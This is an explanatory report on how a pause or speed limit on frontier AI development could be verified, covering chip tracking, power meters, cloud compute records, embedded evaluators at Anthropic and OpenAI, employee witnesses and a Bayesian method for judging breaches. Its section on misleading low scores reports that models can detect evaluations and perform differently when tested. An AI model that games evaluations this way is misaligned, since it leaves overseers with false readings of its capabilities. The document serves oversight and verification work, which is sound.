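New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. *The Closing Window* likewise describes tracking new chips as much easier than tracking those already sold.

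Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to specific corporate owners. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to small companies and unknown owners. It had located the buildings housing just 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites. The hidden run would need less than 1% of the world's chips, so these records can't rule it out.

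Sales records can also be false. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in July 2026 on suspicion of falsifying documents, and later indicted nine people over smuggling servers to China. Even a correct record doesn't show who uses a chip. A White House official alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. If so, a register of chip locations could have listed every chip in its approved place without revealing that Moonshot was using them.

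Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treat where a chip is, who uses it and what it is used for as separate questions. They examine checks for all three that officials, exporters or accredited auditors could have in place in about a year. They designed these checks for export controls but think the same checks could also help monitor an international agreement.

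The US government considered something similar in early 2026. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes a draft rule under which some small buyers could have avoided a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer installed software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster. Larger installations might have had to admit US officials. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

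On-site inspection has a longer history. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another, which has no right to refuse. But Scher notes that no country has ever used this power, so an AI treaty should probably make inspections routine instead of holding them only when one country accuses another. Inspectors can easily confirm that chips are switched off. But if a pause lets companies keep serving customers, inspectors have to find out what the running chips are computing.

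### Measuring a known data centre

A power meter outside the chips doesn't depend on the operator's software, and states could add one to an existing data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used Nvidia A100 chips to measure how much hidden work such a meter could miss. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. Hidden work can exceed the declared capacity because the energy an operation takes varies a lot with the kind of calculation, which the meter can't detect.

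The assumptions behind that worst case might not all hold on a real machine, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues built to test the meter still hid at least 0.41. The limit fell to 0.059 when the inspectors could re-run the declared work and rely on further restrictions. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to 5,900 chips, which is far too few for the 100-day run but plenty for experiments.

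An inspector can check a declared training run by picking random stretches of it, taking the saved model from the start of each one, and repeating the training on computers that both sides trust. If the developer falsified 1% of the stretches, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it falsified 0.1%, the chance would be only 26%. Repeating even 1% of a run of 5e26 operations would occupy 1,000 H100s for nearly five months.

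Re-running has technical problems too. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors have to know how much difference to tolerate. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data that a developer has designed to pass the check. Even a perfect match proves only that the declared work was real, so inspectors would also use a meter to put an upper limit on how much other work the chips could have done.

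A network tap copies the data that chips send one another, and trusted computers then check whether it fits the declared work. States could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips. The traffic includes some of a company's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to examine the device before they trusted it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still includes network taps among its proposals, along with chips that report their own activity.

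Baker and colleagues think on-chip reporting could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. A chip would keep a protected log of the code and models it ran. Some of the necessary features are already common, such as secure boot, which allows only approved software to start the chip. But the operator has physical possession of the chip for years, and the inspecting state also has to trust whoever made it. Kimpson and colleagues say this would require tamper-resistant readings and trusted monitoring firmware, which do not exist yet.

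### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

During pre-training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, and each exchange is roughly as large as the model. Chips that serve customers mostly handle separate requests and send the answers out. An inspector with enough data about the network can usually tell these two kinds of work apart.

Reinforcement learning blurs the difference between training and inference, because most of the chips may spend their time on rollouts (the model's attempts at tasks), which are inference. A smaller group of chips uses the graded attempts to update the model and sends the new version back to the larger group. An inspector who looks only at the larger group can't tell it from chips that serve customers.

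The inspector can instead check whether the model changes. If a company has declared that it will run one fixed model, its outputs should match what a trusted copy produces from the same requests. But a post on the Alignment Forum, *can governments quickly and cheaply slow ai training*, sets a very high standard for such checks. Its author would be confident that they substantially slowed training only if at least one of these conditions held:

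- Tests that keep the chips' processors or memory busy account for more than 95% of their computation.
- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that training can't build on earlier progress.
- Inspectors recompute outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the capacity remains for hidden information.

The author knew of no demonstration that had met any of them. Even these checks would not show how the output is used. A company could run an approved, unchanging model and save its answers to train the next one. To enforce a rule that reserves compute for outside customers, an auditor would need to check who received the answers and what they paid.

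### Runs split to stay under a threshold

A limit on the size of a training run gives developers a reason to split one large run into several smaller ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit so that it isn't reported to the authorities. They consider developers who split a run over time, split it between cloud accounts or providers, or disguise training as other work.

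This method depends on cloud companies. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that they know their customers and record each job's hardware, duration, bandwidth and data transfers. It also assumes that providers would report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, which they mostly don't do yet. Finally, it assumes that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, since a model that took three years or more would be behind the frontier by the time it was finished.

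The procedure first compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. For a legal limit of 1e26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening jobs from 1e24 to catch training runs split into smaller jobs. The procedure then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs, including simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total operations or the combined speed is too high, the regulator inspects the customer.

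Seferis and Fist conclude that the method would catch all three kinds of evasion under their assumptions. They did no experiments, so nobody knows how often the method would miss a real run or raise a false alarm. Their argument about disguised training is persuasive, because adding misleading activity to a job doesn't reduce the operations or bandwidth the training needs.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold low enough that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three to four years. If training takes 1e26 operations, a three-year minimum puts the threshold at about 2,600 H100s. Many companies that only run models for customers use more than that, and the regulator would have to inspect all of them to find the few companies that were training models. The method also doesn't cover a company or state that owns its data centres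 and doesn't report to anyone.

Two trends would weaken the method. As training became more efficient, the thresholds would have to fall, which would catch more ordinary customers. Decentralised training is a more fundamental threat because it reduces the data that separate sites have to exchange. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this communication about 500-fold for models with up to 1 billion parameters, using four servers with eight H100s each. They think a thousandfold reduction would still leave a detectable pattern in a frontier run. But if the pieces of a run could train almost independently, the method would fail, and inspectors would probably need reports from the chips themselves.

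### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a proposal for a "hardwired pause", which would replace training-capable chips with inference-only ones. This would rely less on watching what chips do. Interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, suggest a pause of about ten years that both the United States and China would join.

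Inference-only chips restrict operations that training needs. Some could run only approved models, and the most restrictive would have one model's weights built into the circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the Taalas HC1 as an existing example and says it has ten times the performance of a graphics chip. The proposal's supporters wrote in Mint that such chips aren't very attractive while companies replace their models so often, but would become more attractive if frontier training stopped.

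The change would take years because factories would need time to produce enough of the new chips. In the meantime, governments would have to register nearly all existing training-capable chips and verify that nobody was training frontier models on them. Governments would phase out the old chips as replacements arrived. Fithian thinks registration is feasible because the chips leave long paper trails in sales and tax records. He also points out that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that such a large operation would be very hard to pass off as something else. The group would allow some training-capable chips in internationally governed research centres, where scientists would have to declare their work.

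Stopping production would also prevent compute from piling up during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that both countries obey while their compute keeps growing. The extra compute would let a country that secretly resumed development catch up faster. In one calculation, the time it needs falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. Inspectors who take eight months to uncover a secret programme would therefore find it in time at the start, but not after two years.

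The researchers concede that countries might not sustain the pause without a complete enough count of existing chips. If the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count were all that existed, missing 1% would leave about 200,000, more than enough for the hidden run. The danger is reduced because one developer would still have to gather most of them and find about 200 MW of power. The researchers also accept that factories would need strict monitoring, that today's leading developers could become monopolists, and that policymakers might lose patience.

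Another objection is that inference-only chips could support reinforcement learning by generating a model's attempts at tasks, while a much smaller number of training-capable chips updated the model. A chip with one model built into it would prevent this because it couldn't load the updated version. A more flexible inference chip might not, so it would have to verify that each model was approved. Either kind could still produce training material for use after the pause and run AI research assistants.

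The ten-year duration is the weakest part of the proposal. If training became 3x more efficient every year for ten years, a run that takes 145,000 chips today would need two or three chips. Even at 1.5x a year, it would need only about 2,500. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have less compute for experiments. Scher speculates that a criminal ban on frontier research would reduce the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level. A decade-long pause probably needs restrictions of that kind as well as new chips.

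### Detecting faster research

Sales records, satellites, inspections, power meters and cloud records are best at finding a large forbidden training run. None of them would reliably show that a company was using its permitted chips to make faster progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, so an inspector who could only count chips or measure power would probably have missed the speed-up.

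An inspector has to examine the research itself to see whether it is accelerating. On-chip reports could show which models the company used in its research, and so whether it was obeying a nine-month age rule. Together with network taps, they might also show whether experiments were taking a growing share of the chips. An inspector could learn how efficient the company's methods had become by repeating a training run, testing the finished model and comparing its score with the compute used. That evidence would arrive late, because a company can wait until its next training run to use a new method.

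Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms includes several aimed at research. AI systems could search a company's code and experiment logs for new training methods and report only possible violations to inspectors. Testers could also look for models that are better than the declared work can explain, which would suggest unreported improvements. Both methods work only on organisations that have declared themselves. For the code search, someone also has to make sure the company shows the AI system all of its code and that nobody can trick the system into approving code it should flag.

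Automating research could make it both harder and easier to monitor. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But when they run on declared chips, inspectors could use software to read everything they write, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human staff in the same way.

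## Using evaluators, employees and outside tests

An outside evaluator working inside an AI company can learn things that no record of its chip use would show. Suppose the compute log lists a project called "robustness" that used 40,000 chip-hours. An evaluator who reads the project plan might find that the team judges its success by scores on programming tests, in which case the project is probably capabilities research. The evaluator can also test models the company hasn't released, and ask researchers whether experiments that took a month last year now take a week.

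METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before depended on access to the company's internal information. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's assessment, says METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them internal figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, test results for unreleased models, interviews, and its own forecasts of how future models would perform.

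The forecasts a company made for its own planning would be especially useful for judging a pause, because they are probably the best evidence of how fast it would have moved without the limit. They should date from before anyone proposed the limit, because a company that expects an audit has a reason to forecast fast progress and then claim credit for slowing down.

### What the companies promised and what exists

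Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. In September 2026, for example, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an online interface for 10 business days and gave it five tasks. One was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. METR said it had not set out to check whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies.

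Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators went much further. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that teams from independent organisations would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

By December 2026, both companies had agreements with evaluators, but on very different terms.

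| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Training, deployment and safety practices | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; selected models, data and employees |
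| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks; selected models, tests and results |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience |

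METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the original idea. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's tools are broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less under Anthropic's three-tier system, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

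Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of research speed, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could disclose this and list what was missing, but readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Anthropic's right to redact may have been broader because the assessment began in August, before Amodei's pledge. If Anthropic applies the narrower October terms to METR's next report on research speed, outsiders should be able to check much more of the reasoning.

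OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, thinks only two of the four organisations can talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

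Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, which outsiders know least about.

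Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge, since none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They also won't measure how fast OpenAI's research is moving. OpenAI could break a speed limit while cooperating fully with all four, and they might have no reason to notice.

### A routine for testing unreleased models

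Embedded evaluators would be well placed to run capability tests, because they can see which models exist. Companies have already given outsiders some access to internal models. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was about to launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR designed that exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

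A routine for a pause or speed limit could work as follows:

1. The company registers a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with the evaluator when it saves the file.
2. Every eight weeks, the evaluator tests the checkpoint that the company considers strongest and several others that the evaluator picks at random.
3. The evaluator uses private tasks and replaces some of them each time, since the company's servers may record any task that a model attempts.
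4. Every model gets the same budgets in tokens and money.
5. The company and an outside team each try to get the best performance from the model, and the higher score counts.
6. The evaluator runs the same tests on the model the company had when the limit began, and on several from before it.

The random picks in step 2 make it riskier for a company to put forward a weak checkpoint and call it the strongest. The eight-week interval is a compromise between cost and delay. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so an evaluator testing once a year would have fallen far behind.

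Retesting old models is easy to overlook, but without it, better testing can be mistaken for a better model. Suppose the limit is 7 ECI points a year, and the company's best model scored 150 when the limit took effect. Six months later, the company is allowed a gain of 3.5 points, and its newest checkpoint scores 156. Part of that 6-point gain comes from better testing tools. With those tools the starting model scores 153, so the true gain is 3 points and the company is within its limit. The rule has to require companies to keep their old models in working order so that they can be retested.

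Testing older models also shows how fast the company was improving before the limit, which the evaluator needs to know to judge whether progress has slowed. A gain of 3 points in six months would be a marked slowdown for a company that had been gaining 14 points a year on the same tests, but no slowdown for one that had been gaining 6 points a year.

Tests of public products alone would have missed Anthropic's three models until their release. They also show what a model can do with its public safeguards on, which may block tasks that employees can give to an internal version. The public can't see a company's internal tools or how many copies of a model it runs. Public tests can still reveal a broad trend. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that the abilities most relevant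 to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Why a low score may mislead

A high score on a sound test is good evidence that a model can do the task, but a low score is much harder to interpret because the testers may not have tried hard enough. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots answering a user's question. Such a test would understate the abilities of a model that works for hours with software tools. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, takes time and skill, and a team with 10 business days will probably do it less well than engineers who have used the model for months. If better elicitation would add 3 ECI points, the weaker test would miss about two and a half months of progress at the industry's recent pace.

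A company under a capability limit also has a motive to score badly on evaluations. Marketing offers a partial check, since a company would struggle to tell customers that its new model is a large advance while telling the evaluator that nothing has changed. But this check works only for models the company sells.

Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Apollo and OpenAI found this in earlier joint research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reports signs that the model could sometimes detect an evaluation. If a model does worse when it detects a capability test, the score understates what it can do in ordinary use, even if the company wanted an honest result.

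Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen. From 2009, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. They fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit,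 so the equipment and the roads were unlikely to have caused the high readings.

The researchers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested them again and still found excessive emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the cheating software in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. The European Union later added on-road tests to its approval process.

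The nearest equivalent for AI would be to measure a model on the work it already does. An evaluator could take a random sample of the jobs employees gave the company's models last month and run them on the newest checkpoint. Because the jobs are real, the model would have few clues that it was being tested. The evaluator could also record how often engineers accept the model's code without correcting it. Both measurements require access to internal records and could drift if employees start giving the models harder work, so they are best used as a check on the formal tests. If a model improves a lot at real work while its test score stays flat, the score is probably wrong.

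Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A gap between a model's test scores and its performance in real work therefore shows that the scores are unreliable, but doesn't prove that the company cheated.

### Employees as witnesses

Many forms of evasion only work if people who know about them cooperate. Someone has to label the compute job, choose the checkpoint for the test or open the disguised customer account. An evaluator who can choose whom to interview can find these people.

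Suppose one in ten of a company's research staff knows that a project has a false label. If the evaluator interviews 20 of them at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one knows. If only half of those who know would say so, the chance of hearing about it falls to 64%. If the company chooses the interviewees, the chance could be zero. Random selection also protects the person who talks, because the company can't tell which of the 20 talked.

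When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used interviews, existing internal documents and written answers to its questions. The documents are particularly valuable because nobody wrote them for an auditor. Slack messages have the same advantage, which is one reason critics wanted OpenAI's assessors to see them.

Employees can also come forward without an interview. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

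For a pause, this protection has three gaps:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who notices a mislabelled training run.
- It covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR.
- Breaking a voluntary pause isn't necessarily a violation of SB 53, and the employee may not be able to show that it created a specific danger.

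A company could close the last gap by writing the pause into its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so breaking the pause would then violate the law. The company could deal with the other two gaps in its agreement with the evaluator, by letting any employee or contractor talk to the evaluator and forbidding retaliation.

Other laws protect some whistleblowers. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to a superior. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and former staff, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Neither clearly protects someone who reports a breach of a purely voluntary promise.

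### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three departures from OpenAI in autumn 2026 show how risky contact with an outside evaluator can seem to employees. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways with three individuals". It said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

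Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that remaining employees would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

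OpenAI rejected this account. After the three published a letter to its safety oversight groups on 8 October, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said that its work required a high degree of trust and that the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, but it didn't say what they had shared.

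Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company needs rules about what employees tell outsiders, and someone can break such a rule while doing useful safety work. But the warning Wang describes could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because they don't know which conversations broke the rules. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both sides, as would requiring the company to give written reasons to a neutral party before it dismisses anyone who deals with the evaluator.

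The dispute also affected how people reacted to OpenAI's November agreements. Mowshowitz reports that all three researchers saw them as a retreat from Altman's pledge and thought the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled that, in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

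### Too few, too dependent, too close

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that bank regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

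Krell is probably right about a general audit of safety. Checking a pause is a narrower task, and six people might manage to test a few checkpoints every eight weeks, interview 20 employees and read a sample of project plans. They would still need help from specialists in compute records. Money is less of an obstacle than it was, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But METR, a small organisation, is now embedded at both companies, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to its "monopoly on trust". If METR made a mistake about how to measure progress, it could make the same mistake at both.

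Outside evaluators' dependence on companies' consent is harder to overcome. In an Associated Press report, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that outside audits are "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to. METR said that any of the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn without the public finding out. It also said that it resisted relatively few redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings.

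These concessions may have been reasonable for a pilot about general risks, but a pause needs stricter terms. A company that is about to fail an audit shouldn't be able to leave quietly. The agreement could require the evaluator to announce any withdrawal, refusal or shortened visit, and a law could give evaluators a right of access. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to outside auditors, but it too is voluntary.

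*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of assurance that runs from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A pause that companies have strong reasons to evade would need checks near the top of that scale, and OpenAI's pilots are near the lower end.

Capture is the risk that evaluators come to serve the company they are supposed to check. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Accenture has closer commercial ties to the company it evaluates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded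 evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

METR's record suggests that evaluators who depend on a company for access will sometimes still criticize it. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In November, while METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices, METR again publicly disagreed with the company, over whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. But METR has not yet had to say that a company broke a pause, a finding that could cost the company billions of dollars and end METR's access.

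A regulator could reduce that problem by assigning and paying the evaluators, as it might with compute auditors, and by rotating them every year or two. Rotation has drawbacks, because new people need months to learn how a company works and each change gives more people access to its secrets. Companies have some reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

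## Reaching a finding, and how the pauses of 2026 fare

Someone eventually has to take the compute logs, test scores and interview notes and decide whether the company kept its promise. It could be a regulator, an arbitrator or an outside evaluator, and "judge" covers all of them here. The work has six steps:

1. Fix the wording of the limit and the dates it covers.
2. Fix the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the limit.
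3. Write down what each kind of evidence would look like if the company complied, and what it would look like if the company didn't.
4. Combine the evidence.
5. Put the provisional result to the company and hear its answer.
6. Choose one of four findings: complied, complied in form only, breached, or cannot tell.

The judge should finish the first three steps before looking at any evidence. Otherwise the judge may be tempted to interpret ambiguous words to fit what the inspectors found.

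### Settling the terms first

Suppose a company promised "no large training runs from 1 March to 31 August", and inspectors find a run that began on 20 February and ended on 10 March. The run is a breach only if the promise covered runs already under way. If both readings of the promise are reasonable, the judge should apply each and report if they lead to different findings. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, which also seems fair for a promise that a company drafted alone.

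A judge can find out whether a forbidden run took place without knowing how fast the company would otherwise have moved. Finding out whether the pause delayed anything requires that baseline, so the judge needs the company's forecasts from before the limit and a working copy of the starting model. If nobody kept these, the judge may be able to rule out a breach but not to decide between "complied" and "complied in form only".

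### Weighing the evidence

For a halt on large training runs, the third step might produce a table like this one.

| Evidence | If the company complied | If the company breached | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute log | No large job, and nearly all chip-hours explained | A large job or an unexplained gap | Broken or newly installed chips |
| Power use | Lower, unless other work filled the chips | Near its usual level during training | Heavy customer demand |
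| Saved checkpoints | None from a new large run | At least one dated within the halt | Staff copied an old file |
| Capability tests | Little change | A rise, usually after some months | Better tools around an old model |
| Random interviews | Nobody knows of a run | Somebody probably does | A misunderstanding |
| Product launches | Possible, with finished models | Possible | Not applicable |
| The company's statement | "We complied" | "We complied" | Not applicable |

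The last two rows are nearly useless because they look the same whether the company breached or complied. The usual measure of a piece of evidence's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing it if the company breached divided by the chance of seeing it if the company complied. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's view of whether the company breached.

In an invented case, a company has promised a six-month halt. The judge starts with a 10% probability of breach, perhaps based on how often companies in other industries broke similar promises, and then receives three pieces of evidence.

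| Evidence | Chance if breached | Chance if complied | Likelihood ratio | Probability of breach so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use stayed near its usual training level | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| The log left 5% of chip-hours unexplained | 40% | 10% | 4 | 57% |
| None of 20 random interviewees knew of a run | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 40% |

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so

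1/9 × 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6/9.

Odds of 6 to 9 are a probability of 6/15, or 40%.

Multiplying the ratios is only valid if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, once we take as given that the company did or did not breach. Suppose they aren't. Any chips that run without an entry in the log also draw power, so whenever the log has a gap of this size, the meter reads high as well. Technicians stress-testing a batch of new chips would produce both signals at once. The chance of seeing the two together is then just the chance of seeing the gap, 40% if the company breached and 10% if it complied. The meter reading adds nothing, and the judge should count only the 4:

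1/9 × 4 × 0.5 = 2/9,

which is a probability of about 18%.

Counting one cause twice has more than doubled the apparent probability of a breach. In practice the overlap is usually partial, so the correct probability here would probably lie between 18% and 40%. The same mistake is easy to make with news coverage, because five newspapers that report the same company blog post are one piece of evidence.

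Looking for one piece of evidence with a different origin is usually better than looking for more of the same kind. If inspectors found a checkpoint of an undeclared large model, dated within the halt, and thought this 50 times as likely after a breach as without one, the probability of a breach would rise from 18% to about 92%.

The result also depends on the starting probability. With the ratios of 4 and 0.5, a judge who started at 30% would end at 46%, and one who started at 2% would end at about 4%. Nobody has a good record of broken AI pauses, so the judge should publish the starting figure and let readers substitute their own.

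### How sure a judge should be

Whether 18% or 40% is enough for an accusation depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *F* be the cost of a false accusation, *M* the cost of a missed breach, and *p* the probability of a breach. Accusing the company has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Accusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

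If a false accusation and a missed breach are equally bad, the threshold for accusing a company is 50%. If a missed breach is twice as bad, the threshold falls to about 33%, and the judge would accuse a company based on the double-counted evidence but not after correcting it.

A false accusation can drive away a company's customers and investors, and it makes other companies less willing to let evaluators in. A missed breach lets a dangerous capability arrive early and puts rivals who kept their word at a disadvantage. I doubt a government and a company would agree on how much worse one error is than the other, so it is best to settle the threshold for a finding before a case arises.

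Different actions also need different thresholds. Asking for maintenance records takes little effort and is sensible when the probability of a breach is 5%. An unannounced inspection might need 20%, and a public finding of breach might need 90%, which treats a false accusation as nine times as bad as a missed breach. Without steps like these, routine checks would produce repeated false accusations. If a regulator checks ten companies every month and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about six false alarms a year even if every company complies.

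### The company's answer and the four findings

In the example, the company might reply that its technicians were stress-testing new chips. It could support this with delivery notes and serial numbers, which the inspectors could compare with the supplier's records. If a company in breach would be only a tenth as likely as a compliant one to produce records that hold up, the probability of a breach falls from 18% to about 2%. If the company can't produce any records, the judge should raise the estimate, though not by much if they could plausibly have gone missing.

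The company should see all the evidence except what would identify an employee who talked in confidence. It should also have a deadline to respond, since settling a dispute over a three-month pause is of little use if it takes a year.

With 5% and 90% as the lines, a judge could use the four findings like this:

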